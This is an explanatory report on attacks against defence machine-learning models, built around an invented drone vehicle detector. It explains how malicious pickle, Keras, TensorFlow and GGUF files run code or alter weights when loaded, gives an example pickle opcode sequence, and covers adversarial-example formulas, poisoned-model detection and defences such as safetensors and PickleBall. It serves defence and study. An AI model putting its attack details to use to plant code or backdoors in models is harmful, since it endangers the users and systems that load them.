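# Security threats to machine-learning models in defence: unsafe model files, tampering, data leakage, model copying and supply-chain compromise

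## What a military machine-learning model consists of, and where it can be attacked

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned from examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Armed forces use such models to find vehicles in aerial imagery, flag unusual network traffic or search large collections of documents. Models run on ordinary computers, so attackers can reach them through stolen passwords and unpatched servers, as they can with other software. Models also have weaknesses of their own. A model's file can run hidden code, an intruder can alter the learned numbers without leaving a visible trace, and the model's answers can reveal the data behind it or let an outsider build a copy.

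United States law now names these weaknesses. On 18 December 2025, the President signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy and authorises military spending (White House, *CONGRESSIONAL BILL S. 1071 SIGNED INTO LAW*, 2025). Section 1512 of the Act requires a single AI security policy for the whole Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025.

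The following example is invented, but each step is ordinary. A contractor building a vehicle detector for drones downloads a public image model from a model hub (a site, such as Hugging Face, where people publish and download models) and trains it further on classified drone imagery until it marks trucks and armoured vehicles. A technician carries the finished file to a network with no internet connection, and from there it goes onto a small computer aboard the aircraft.

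### Weights, architecture and loading code

The architecture of a model is the plan of its calculation: how many steps there are, in which order, and what arithmetic each one does. The weights are the learned numbers that go into that arithmetic. A typical step, or layer, takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a second learned list b and replaces anything negative with zero:

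y = max(0, Wx + b)

With inputs of 1.0 and 0.3, weights of 0.5 and −1, and b = 0.2, the result is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4. Changing the second weight to −3 lowers the sum to −0.2, so the unit outputs zero. The file stays the same size and still loads normally.

A photograph enters the first layer as a grid of brightness values, and the last layer gives, for example, a score for each type of vehicle. Even small networks have many weights in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, worked with tiny image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, has 0.8 billion.

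Weights need other software to run. Loading code, usually part of a software library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, reads the file, rebuilds the architecture in memory and puts each weight in its place. Other code resizes the camera image, rescales its brightness and sends the model's answer to a screen or another program. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, by Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, treats the model as one component among sensors, data storage and other software. It points out that an attacker who alters the rescaling step can skew the model's answers. An inspector who checked only the vehicle detector's weights would miss this change.

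### Training, fine-tuning and delivery

Training usually starts from random weights. The training program shows the model a batch of labelled examples, measures how wrong the answers are (the loss, L) and moves every weight a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller:

new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight w rises, and η sets the size of the step. After updating the weights, the program takes the next batch. Training can improve a model quickly. One of Ahmed's networks sorted small satellite pictures into six kinds of land cover, such as trees, water and roads. It learned from 64,800 images in batches of 128, without anyone writing a description of each class. After three updates it was right on 36% of the test images, slightly worse than always guessing the most common class. The fourth update raised its accuracy on a separate set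 of check images from 35.6% to 76.6%, and a full training run ended at 99.57% on the test images.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure, except that it starts from weights somebody else has already trained. This saves a great deal of time and money. The public model behind the vehicle detector already distinguishes edges, textures and shapes, so the contractor only has to train it to recognise vehicles seen from above. The contractor also inherits anything else in those starting weights.

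To deliver the model, the contractor saves it from memory to a file, which is called serialisation. Loading the file back into memory is called deserialisation. Some file formats hold little more than numbers, while others can hold instructions that run when somebody loads the file.

The model file often changes again before it is loaded onto the aircraft. Smith and Ingram describe how engineers shrink models for small onboard computers, for instance by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 or by removing weights that contribute little, and how they convert files from one library's format to another's. Both steps give an attacker another place to interfere. They also change the weights, so the model on the aircraft differs slightly from the one the contractor tested.

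### Why nobody can read the weights like source code

A reviewer who suspects a back door in ordinary software can search the source code for, say, a line that lets in anyone who types a certain password, but a model's weights contain no such line. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research into how networks work internally, explains that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Examining one unit at a time doesn't help much, because single units respond to several unrelated things. The network can also learn a method that no person would think of. For example, researchers found that a small network trained on a simple form of addition had learned to use Fourier transforms, a tool from the mathematics of waves, instead of carrying digits as a person would.

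This now needs a caveat. In 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading language model, could identify which game a small neural network played from its raw weights. The finding held up, within limits, when Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test at the Alan Turing Institute in London for *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra named the game 12 times out of 12 and fell to chance when they shuffled the weights, so it was not just guessing. But it got most of its information from the first layer, which records where things sit on the board. On three new games the team designed, it recovered the layout but mostly missed how the games worked.

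Network size also seems to matter. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), a study of steering a real tractor, reports Liu and Yang's finding that Astra without tools read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. The game networks are larger than that, which fits with the idea that the first layer alone is enough to identify the game.

The London team also found a network that is readable. Astra had written it to play the game Breakout, choosing the weights directly instead of training them. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were not zero. Two language models translated the network into Python code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions that the team tried. Normal training makes a network unreadable by spreading its behaviour over nearly all of its weights, most of them small.

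Ahmed's test comes closest to the vehicle detector. Ahmed gave all the satellite network's weights to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, without saying what the network was for. Claude mistook it for a classifier of animal photographs and labelled one output "frog", although a feature that favours that output activates most on trees. Claude did some real arithmetic on the weights, but it took the meaning of the outputs from a famous public dataset. An officer who asked a language model to interpret the vehicle detector's weights might well get a confident description of a different model, though these tests were mostly single runs on small networks.

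For security the more useful question may be whether a reader can at least tell a bad model from a good one. Here the results are better, though uneven:

- Goworek and colleagues poisoned small language models and asked Astra to spot them. When the poison went in during the original training, Astra succeeded in all 10 runs. When it went in during a later round of training, Astra succeeded 7 times out of 10, and it caught a malicious add-on in 23 of 32 cases. It never worked out what the trigger was or what the bad behaviour looked like.
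- Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, had Claude pick the flattering one of two small language models from weights alone, and it succeeded in 6 of 6 runs. Astra had failed all 4 attempts in the MIT study, which used a different set-up.
- *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes language models specially trained to read weights. At a setting that caught 94% of the bad networks they also flagged 20% of the clean ones, and the networks had only about 2,000 weights.

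This is enough to flag a file as suspicious, but not to certify it as safe. If the reader misses the trigger, the drone unit cannot learn from it which vehicles its detector would ignore, or when.

### What attackers want, and how much they can see

Security engineers classify harm by which of three goals it undermines: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system does what its owners intended) and availability (the system works when they need it). For the vehicle detector, a breach of confidentiality could show an enemy what the training imagery contained, a breach of integrity could leave one type of truck unmarked, and a breach of availability could slow the detector until it cannot keep up with the video. All three kinds of compromise have already happened to machine-learning systems, according to *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), guidance from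 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the American standards agency, uses the same three goals but calls confidentiality "privacy".

What an attacker can do depends heavily on access. An attacker with full (white-box) access has the model's weights and architecture and can calculate how any change would affect the output. An attacker with query-only (black-box) access can only send inputs and see the outputs, as a customer of an online service does. Many real cases fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

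The difference is easiest to see with an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered to cause an error. In a well-known case, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a school bus made a model call it an ostrich, though the picture still looked like a bus to a person. An attacker with full access can get such a pattern by turning the training procedure around. Training changes the weights to make the loss smaller. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture x to make the loss larger:

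x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

The attack changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, depending on which direction increases the model's error. Attacks of this kind also work on physical objects, and researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Attackers who can only query the model cannot calculate the loss gradient ∂L/∂x, but they can use the model's answers to estimate which changes will cause an error. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

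Attackers can also practise on a different model. The NCSC guidance warns that fine-tuned models are especially exposed to this if the public model they came from is known, because the two remain very similar. An enemy who learned which public model the contractor had downloaded could design a camouflage pattern to fool that model, and the pattern would have a fair chance of fooling the detector too. The enemy wouldn't need to query the detector to do this.

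Smith and Ingram doubt that serious attackers will use many of these academic attacks. They argue that such attacks may fail outside the laboratory, and that someone who has already broken into the system has more practical ways to make it give a wrong answer. That seems right for anyone who can reach the model file, since they can replace it without any mathematics. The argument is less convincing for an enemy who can't reach the file and can only change how objects look to the system's sensors, for example by painting trucks.

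NIST notes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography sometimes provides, and that engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. Defenders should therefore not expect comparable guarantees.

### The threats named in Section 1512

The law names seven threats but does not define them there, according to the unofficial copy of its text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The definitions below follow the field's usual usage.

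- "Model serialization attacks": someone hides code in a saved model, and the code runs when a user loads the file.
- "Model tampering": someone changes the model's behaviour without permission, through its training data, its weights, its computation graph (the stored plan of its calculation), the code around it or the memory it runs in.
- "Data leakage": someone recovers information about the training data from the model or its outputs. (The phrase is loose enough to cover what users type into a running system too.)
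- "Adversarial prompt injection": someone plants text that a language model mistakes for an instruction.
- "Model extraction": someone builds a copy of the model by sending it queries and studying the answers.
- "Model jailbreaks": a user words a request so that a language model drops its safeguards.
- "Supply chain attacks": someone compromises a supplier of data, models, software or hardware, and through it the customers.

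Adversarial examples are missing, although the word "including" in front of the list leaves room for them.

Prompt injection and jailbreaks act through text given to a running model, so they mostly concern chatbots and the systems built on them. They don't apply to the vehicle detector, which reads no text. The other five threats concern a model's file, weights, training data and suppliers, and they apply to the detector as much as to a chatbot. The two groups can overlap. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, supply-chain guidance co-signed by the US National Security Agency, notes that poisoned data can carry a prompt injection.

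### What is different in defence

Most of this also applies to banks and hospitals, but armed forces face the same attacks under worse conditions, partly because their opponents include states. A state can spend years getting into a small supplier or placing an insider there, and it doesn't need to profit from the attack. Congress evidently had states in mind, since in Section 1512 it also asked for an assessment of the risk from models made by companies based or operating in "foreign countries of concern".

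A military model can also be captured along with the equipment it runs on. A bank can keep its model in a guarded building, but the vehicle detector is carried on an aircraft that flies over the enemy. If the aircraft comes down more or less intact, an enemy who had no access to the model may gain full access. Smith and Ingram mention an attack in which someone with physical access to a graphics processor extracts entire models from the unencrypted traffic between the processor and the rest of the computer. Encrypting the disk would not stop this attack, because the weights have to reach the processor in usable form.

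A disconnected network makes the detector harder to copy but slower to update. An outsider cannot send it thousands of queries over the internet, which would be the easiest way to copy it. But updates also have to be carried in by hand. If somebody finds a flaw in the loading library, or a back door in the public model that the contractor started from, a connected company can replace the file that afternoon. The drone unit has to learn of the problem, get a new file approved and carry it across, and it flies with the old file until then.

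Classified training data makes leakage more serious and checking harder. Even confirming that a picture of a certain depot was in the detector's training set could help an enemy, because it would show that a drone had been over that depot. There is a reasonable case for guarding the weights as closely as the imagery. Secrecy also keeps out the independent researchers who test public models. If the contractor's data turns out to be poisoned, only people with the right clearance can look for the bad pictures and retrain the detector.

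## Model files that run code when they are loaded

The first risk comes when the contractor opens the downloaded model, before any training starts. PyTorch saves models with pickle, Python's built-in serialisation format. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical PyTorch file as a ZIP archive with a pickle inside it. A pickle is a small program, and Python rebuilds the model by running it. Debian's *pickle.rst*, a copy of Python's manual page, warns that the format "is not secure" and that a malicious file can run any code its maker chooses.

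### How Python reads a pickle

The loader reads the file one instruction at a time and keeps unfinished pieces on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. The loader has about 70 instructions, according to *Malice in Chains*, a conference talk by Janus, Bonner and Wickens from the security company HiddenLayer. Most of them only build plain values. To rebuild the dictionary `{"class": "truck"}`, for example, the loader puts an empty dictionary on the stack, then the string "class", then the string "truck". The instruction `SETITEM` takes the two strings off the stack and enters them in the dictionary as a key and its value. `STOP` ends the program, and the loader returns whatever is on top of the stack.

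That sequence is harmless, but a model contains more than strings and numbers. A PyTorch tensor (a table of weights) is an object with its own type and internal structure, and a function has to assemble it. Pickle therefore also has instructions, such as GLOBAL, that import a Python function by name, and an instruction, REDUCE, that calls it.

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how an honest programmer uses this. The programmer gives the tensor's class a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. When Python saves the tensor, it writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. When someone loads the file, Python imports the function, calls it and puts the result on the stack. In the paper's example, the function reads a file of weights and returns a finished tensor.

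This is why pickle can save almost any Python object, including types created after the format was designed. However, the unrestricted loader doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with tensors. JSON, a common text format for data, has no such instructions. According to the Python documentation's *pickle* page, loading untrusted JSON does not in itself let an attacker run code, but JSON can't express everything that pickle can, such as two parts of an object sharing a third.

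### A file that prints a line

The following pickle is harmless. It imports Python's print function and calls it with the word "hello".

| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 2 | Selects version 2 of the format | empty |
| GLOBAL builtins print | Imports the function print | print |
| BINUNICODE "hello" | Adds a string | print, "hello" |
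| TUPLE1 | Wraps the top item as a set of arguments | print, ("hello",) |
| REDUCE | Takes off both items, calls print("hello") and adds the return value | None |
| STOP | Ends the program and returns the top item | empty |

A pickle file can call a function, such as one that prints a word on the screen, when the loader reaches a REDUCE instruction. This happens before the loader has produced an object to inspect, and even if loading crashes at the next instruction, the function has already been called. Loading a suspicious pickle to see what is in it is therefore a mistake. Python's pickletools module can list the file's instructions without running them.

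A user would notice that this file returns nothing useful. Janus and colleagues added a similar sequence to ResNet-18, a well-known image classifier. When they loaded the altered file, Python printed "hello" and then returned the model's weights as usual. Their sequence called a function that runs any Python code passed to it as text, so it could have run a long program instead of the short print command.

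Removing REDUCE from the format would not solve the problem. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts pickle's risky instructions into those that import something, those that invoke it and those that alter an object. Several instructions besides REDUCE can invoke code. Some create an object from a class, which runs the class's set-up code, and BUILD, which restores an object's saved state, can call a method of that object. SETITEM, though harmless in the dictionary example, can change an object that other parts of the running program already use. Legitimate models need these instructions too. When Janus and colleagues ran a checking tool on the altered ResNet-18, it flagged both the injected call and the ordinary PyTorch functions that rebuild the weights.

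### What the attacker gains

The hidden code runs with the same permissions as the program that loads the file. On the contractor's training machine, that program can read the drone imagery, which it needs for training. It can probably also read any saved passwords or access keys that the contractor uses to reach other systems, and it can use the network. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security research, demonstrated this kind of access by adding a command to a PyTorch model. The command read a Google Cloud credential from the researcher's own computer. The model still made the expected prediction, so a user who tested it would have seen nothing wrong.

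*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes malicious model files found on Hugging Face. One repository looked like a small add-on for a larger model. When loaded, its file collected the user's name, the computer's name, the list of user accounts and the environment variables (settings that often include passwords), and sent them out over ordinary encrypted web connections. Another repository was presented as a language model that needs about 300 MB of weights, but its main file was only 10.2 kB. The file opened a reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and runs the commands the attacker sends.

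Attackers often don't know what kind of computer their code will run on, as the security company Trail of Bits explains in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*. If the loading program has few permissions and a firewall blocks outgoing connections, the code may achieve little. On the drone unit's disconnected network, it could not send the imagery out.

But the code could still sabotage the vehicle detector without a network connection. Trail of Bits built an attack called Sleepy Pickle that changes the model as it loads and does nothing else to the computer. In their demonstration, the added code edited GPT-2-XL, an older language model, so that it told users that drinking bleach cures the flu. The added code can increase the file's size by less than 0.1%. Because the changed weights exist only in memory, the stored weights would still match the original's, although a checksum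 of the whole file would differ. The code can also check the date or time zone first and stay inactive outside the intended time or place.

Trail of Bits points out that an attacker can alter a model without tampering with its file, because a malicious pickle holding other data can change the model if the same program loads both. The contractor would therefore have to worry about every pickle that the training program opens.

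### Other formats that carry code

Keras, another library for building neural networks, lets developers use their own Python function as a layer, called a Lambda layer. The older Keras file format, HDF5, stores that function as compiled Python code next to the weights. Janus and colleagues added a Lambda layer to a model, and loading the file printed a message that the model had been hijacked. Newer versions of Keras have a "safe mode", on by default, that is supposed to block these functions.

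TorchScript is a PyTorch format for models that have to run without Python. It stores the model's calculation as code in a restricted form of Python, together with the weights. Kellas and colleagues list it, along with pickle and HDF5, as a format that allows executable content during loading, but they focus on pickle because almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use it.

A TensorFlow SavedModel file holds the model's computation graph. Most of the operations in the graph are arithmetic, but TensorFlow also has operations that read or write files or list the contents of a folder. Janus and colleagues made a model that returned the contents of a file on the user's computer as its prediction. With this format, the danger comes mainly when somebody uses the model, so loading it without incident is little evidence that it is safe.

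Researchers have disagreed about whether an attacker can use a SavedModel to run arbitrary code. Janus and colleagues held that a SavedModel graph cannot do so directly, and Zhao and colleagues left such models out of their closer analysis for much the same reason. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, class SavedModel as open to arbitrary code execution by design. Later evidence supports their view. Ali and Case tested four published attacks that use only TensorFlow's own operations, and one achieved code execution while another opened a command shell. An attacker can also run code indirectly, by using an operation that writes files to overwrite a program that somebody runs later.

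ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, also stores a graph but normally allows only a fixed set of mathematical operators. Janus and colleagues knew of no code execution through it, but they reported directory traversal, in which a file path stored in the model points outside the model's folder to other files on the computer.

Language models often come as GGUF files. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), a GGUF file has a header, a block of metadata and the weights. The metadata usually includes a chat template, which is text that tells the software how to turn a conversation into the single string that the model reads. The software loads the template automatically, and anyone with a file editor can change it without touching the weights. A changed template could add an instruction to every conversation. This would alter the model's answers but would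 not in itself run a program on the computer, and Zhao and colleagues count GGUF among the formats with no known route for injecting code. A flaw in the software that interprets the template could still let an attacker inject code.

Code that runs on loading can also be outside the model file. If a model has an unusual architecture, its repository may include Python files that define it, and the loader imports and runs them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes how this works on Hugging Face, where users must first set `trust_remote_code` to true, and gives DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese language model, as an example. Digregorio and colleagues found that PyTorch Hub has even less protection, because it can download a public repository from GitHub and run its loading script without scanning anything. Storing the weights in safetensors, a format that holds only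 numbers, doesn't stop this separate code from running.

File extensions are not a reliable guide either. NumPy's array files can contain pickles, although Zhao and colleagues classed them as safe because they hold tables of numbers. NumPy puts a pickle in the file when it saves an array of general Python objects, and runs that pickle only if the user allows it. Some attackers or testers evidently count on users doing so, since Ali and Case found four malicious NumPy files.

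### Code by design and bugs in the loader

Software that runs code from a pickle, a Lambda layer or a repository script is working as its developers intended, and removing the feature would stop many legitimate models from loading. Other attacks exploit a bug in the loading software that makes it mishandle a file that should have been harmless.

CVE-2025-1550 is an example of such a mistake (CVE numbers come from a public catalogue of software flaws). Newer Keras files describe the model's architecture in JSON, which contains no code. However, the description names each layer's class, and Keras looked up whatever name it found. Digregorio and colleagues showed that the file could instead name a Python function that starts other programs. Keras would then call that function while loading the file, even in safe mode. The developers fixed this in version 3.9 by accepting names from only a few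 trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. In all, the team found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and in Skops, a library that offers a similar format for scikit-learn models.

One of the six is harder to classify. If a user loaded an old HDF5 file with safe mode switched on, Keras silently ignored the setting and ran the Lambda code anyway. Running that code was part of the old format's design, but ignoring the setting looks like a bug. Google's security team marked the report "Won't Fix", saying it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the problem in version 3.11.3.

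This distinction matters to the drone unit because the remedies differ. To fix a loader bug, the unit needs the corrected version of Keras, which somebody has to carry in by hand. Updating Python does not make pickle safe, so the unit has to avoid the format, use a loader that permits only certain functions, as PyTorch now does by default, or load the file somewhere it can do no damage.

### How many models contain malicious code

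Pickle files are still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues used nearly the same popularity threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 9.3%. The second figure is lower partly because Qin and colleagues checked more strictly, whereas Kellas and colleagues went by file extension. Even so, new models seem less likely to use pickle, while the older files stay online. Some of the newer pickle files come from major organisations, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

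Far fewer files contain anything malicious, and the number depends heavily on what one counts. Zhao and colleagues ran a detection system for three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company. Protect AI, a security company that partners with Hugging Face to scan its public models, published its totals in *4M Models Scanned* (2025). Ali and Case scanned new uploads in 2026.

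| Count | Models searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, July 2024 | 705,991 models on Hugging Face, old and new | 91 malicious models |
| Protect AI, 1 April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories | 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models |
| Ali and Case, 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 145,000 new models on Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle | 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face |
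| Ali and Case, continued to 19 August 2026 | 224,164 models on Hugging Face | 105 more malicious models |

Protect AI's figure is thousands of times larger than the others because, unlike them, it counts issues, and a flagged model had about seven on average. An issue can also be something a model could do, with no sign that anyone has used it for harm. For example, in an older, undated count, Protect AI found that 3,354 of more than 400,000 models used functions able to run arbitrary code. The database that lists the company's findings sorts models into Safe, Unsafe and Suspicious, and users can dispute an entry, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*.

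Several teams have checked such flags by hand. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses in model files of getattr, a standard Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Hugging Face labels getattr unsafe because an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous, but the team found no case in which an attacker had done so. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe", and every one was benign. Most were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a family of object detectors whose files use getattr to rebuild the model. If the contractor built the vehicle detector from YOLO, it could easily get the same label.

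Ali and Case made the most direct comparison between flagged models and confirmed malicious ones. They ran four scanners on 10,000 models, and together the scanners flagged 565. Manual inspection confirmed 8 of these as malicious, about one in seventy. Because this was one sample with one set of tools, it would be wrong to apply the same ratio to Protect AI's 51,700 models, but the result is a strong reason not to report those models as attacks.

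The smaller counts also need some care. Zhao and colleagues had researchers read the suspicious code, and some of it was proof-of-concept work by other researchers that posed no direct harm. Such work is not always easy to tell from an attack. One account had uploaded ten models with warnings and the label "for research use", but the models connected to outside servers. The count may also be too low, since the team examined in depth only pickle-type files (76 of the 91) and Keras Lambda layers (the other 15).

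Ali and Case ran each model in an isolated machine and recorded the system calls it made. This avoids most false alarms but misses code that stays inactive during the test. On the 10,000-model sample, their system caught only 5 of the 8 malicious files. They defined "malicious" broadly. After finding a model whose hidden code only ran a standard command for creating an empty file, they added that behaviour to their list of attack patterns. They described only four of the 146 models they found in 2026 as real-world malware.

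Ali and Case's first scan of Hugging Face found about one malicious model in 2,600 uploads, compared with one in 7,800 for Zhao and colleagues. This does not show that the problem tripled in two years, because Zhao and colleagues searched everything on the site, including 133,058 empty repositories, while Ali and Case looked only at new uploads and used a different test. The four pieces of real malware come to roughly one in 80,000 models.

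Users may still download a malicious model soon after it is uploaded. The reverse-shell model had 108 downloads in three days before Ali and Case caught it, and another malicious model had 126 within an hour of its upload. Some of those downloads may well have come from automated scanners and mirrors rather than people.

All these figures are a poor guide to the contractor's own risk, because they cover files that strangers uploaded to public sites. Digregorio and colleagues also consider an attacker who sends a model directly to one victim by email or shared storage, and a search of Hugging Face would not find that file.

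## Safer file formats, restricted loaders and scanners

The most effective way for the contractor to limit what any model file can do is to accept only formats that contain no executable instructions. The contractor needs such limits because counts of malicious files on Hugging Face don't show whether a particular file is safe.

### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of the header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file holds the weights as raw bytes.

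A layer with the weights 0.5 and −1 and the added number b = 0.2 could have this header, if each number takes 32 bits:

```
{"W":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[1,2],"data_offsets":[0,8]},"b":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[1],"data_offsets":[8,12]}}
```

The file starts with an 8-byte number, 110, which is the length of the header in bytes. Twelve bytes of data follow the header, eight for W and four for b, so the whole file is 130 bytes.

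To load a safetensors file, the software reads the length of the JSON header, parses the header and copies each range of bytes it lists into a tensor. The software never looks up a function by name, so the file's creator cannot choose a function for it to call. The loader could still have a bug, such as failing to check that the listed byte positions lie inside the file. Kellas and colleagues report that people consider the format secure, following independent audits.

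Safetensors doesn't check whether a model's weights are the right ones, so an attacker can save altered weights in the format. Digregorio and colleagues point out that a safetensors file also lacks the model's architecture, which shifts the trust problem to the code that supplies the architecture.

A repository that offers a model in safetensors may also contain a pickle. Kellas and colleagues found that developers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old pickle for users with older software. Fine-tuned versions of the language models Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes come with an extra pickle that holds the training settings. The contractor has to check which file the software opens.

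Safetensors is safe because it can express so little, not because it uses JSON. Keras and Skops also use JSON, yet Digregorio and colleagues found flaws in both. Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". ONNX, which has a fixed set of operators, falls between Safetensors and these two formats in how much it can express. The documentation of scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of machine learning, calls ONNX the most secure way to save a model. However, it recommends ONNX only for making predictions, and many scikit-learn models cannot be converted to it.

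### PyTorch's weights-only mode

If a model is available only as a pickle, PyTorch can load it in weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6. The loader still reads the pickle one instruction at a time, but when an instruction names a function or class, it checks the name against a short list of those needed to rebuild tensors. In the file that prints "hello", the loader would stop at the GLOBAL instruction, before the call, because `print` is not on the list.

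The short list also blocks legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that the mode would block. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month. Many of the blocked functions came from major libraries such as NumPy. Users can add functions to the list, but they have to work out for themselves which are safe.

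Some library developers switch off PyTorch's restricted loading mode. Flair, a text-processing library, does this inside its own loading function because its models need functions that the mode doesn't allow. Anyone who loads a Flair model therefore gets the unrestricted loader, even with the newest PyTorch, and may never notice.

Security researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could run code even when the user had switched on weights-only mode. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. It affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and the developers fixed it in 2.6.0. In a report reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, Zhou points out that PyTorch's documentation had treated the mode as safe.

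A machine in the drone unit that still runs PyTorch 2.5.1 has the restricted-loading option but not the fix for it, so turning the option on is not enough. Outdated versions are probably common even where updating is easy. Digregorio and colleagues found that even after Keras 3.9 was released with important security fixes, versions from 2023 were still downloaded far more than most newer releases.

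### How users respond to the word "safe"

Digregorio and colleagues also asked practitioners to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running short scripts that load a shared model. The answers come from the 53 respondents who had loaded or shared models before.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort | Respondents worried about hidden code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 |
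| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 |

Respondents found Keras's `safe_mode` setting more reassuring than PyTorch's `weights_only`, although PyTorch's is stricter. The name `safe_mode` may partly explain this, but respondents may also have disliked having to supply the architecture code separately in PyTorch. The sample was small and came from social media and personal contacts, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact numbers.

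In the same survey, 39 of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable if the model came from a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans its files. Of the five hubs the team compared, only Hugging Face documented any scanning. Several weeks after the six flaws the team had discovered became public, it uploaded working attacks for them with Hugging Face's permission. Two of the malicious files were in a format that none of the site's scanners supported. The site labelled both "Safe", although "not checked" would have been more useful. It also labelled two Keras models "Unsafe" because each had a Lambda layer, even though the layer did nothing.

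### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

PyTorch refuses many models because it uses the same list of allowed functions for all of them. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which derives a separate list for each library from that library's source code. They reasoned that a legitimate file needs only the functions that rebuild its own kind of model, and that anything else in the file is suspicious.

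PickleBall keeps a queue of classes to examine, starting with the class of the model itself. It treats each class in the queue as follows:

- If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall finds the function that the method returns. It allows files to import and call that function, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue.
- If the class has no such method, PickleBall allows files to import the class. It then adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.

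Suppose the vehicle detector's class is called Detector and has one attribute, a Tensor. PickleBall allows files to import Detector and adds Tensor to the queue. Tensor's `__reduce__` method returns a function called read_weights, so PickleBall allows files to import and call read_weights. The queue is now empty, so the policy is finished. It lists only Detector and read_weights, so it doesn't allow `print`.

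When a user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the policy. If the file imports something the policy does not allow, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This helps benign files that contain leftovers from training, including twelve Flair models that still worked.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. PickleBall and weights-only mode both blocked all 84. They differed in how many benign models they could load:

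| Library | Benign models | Loaded in weights-only mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence Transformers (text) | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 (object detection) | 63 | 0 | 19 |
| Eleven other libraries | 81 | 81 | 79 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from four libraries. It does worst on object detectors, which is a problem for the drone contractor, but the cause looks fixable. Most of the rejected YOLO files refer to the library's classes by inconsistent names, and PickleBall's list has only one version of each name.

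PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files in the test, but none had been made to defeat it. Earlier scanners had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the team had made the other two to get past scanners. Qin and colleagues later ran one of the 84 in a sandbox and found it harmless. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that combines permitted functions to do harm, but they could not rule one out. For YOLOv11, the policy lets a file import 1,816 items but call only 61 functions, which would limit an attacker's options.

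PickleBall took at most 30 seconds to work out a library's policy and typically slowed loading by less than 2%. But it relies on the library itself being trustworthy, and five of the 16 libraries needed small manual changes to their source code before PickleBall could analyse them.

### Scanners

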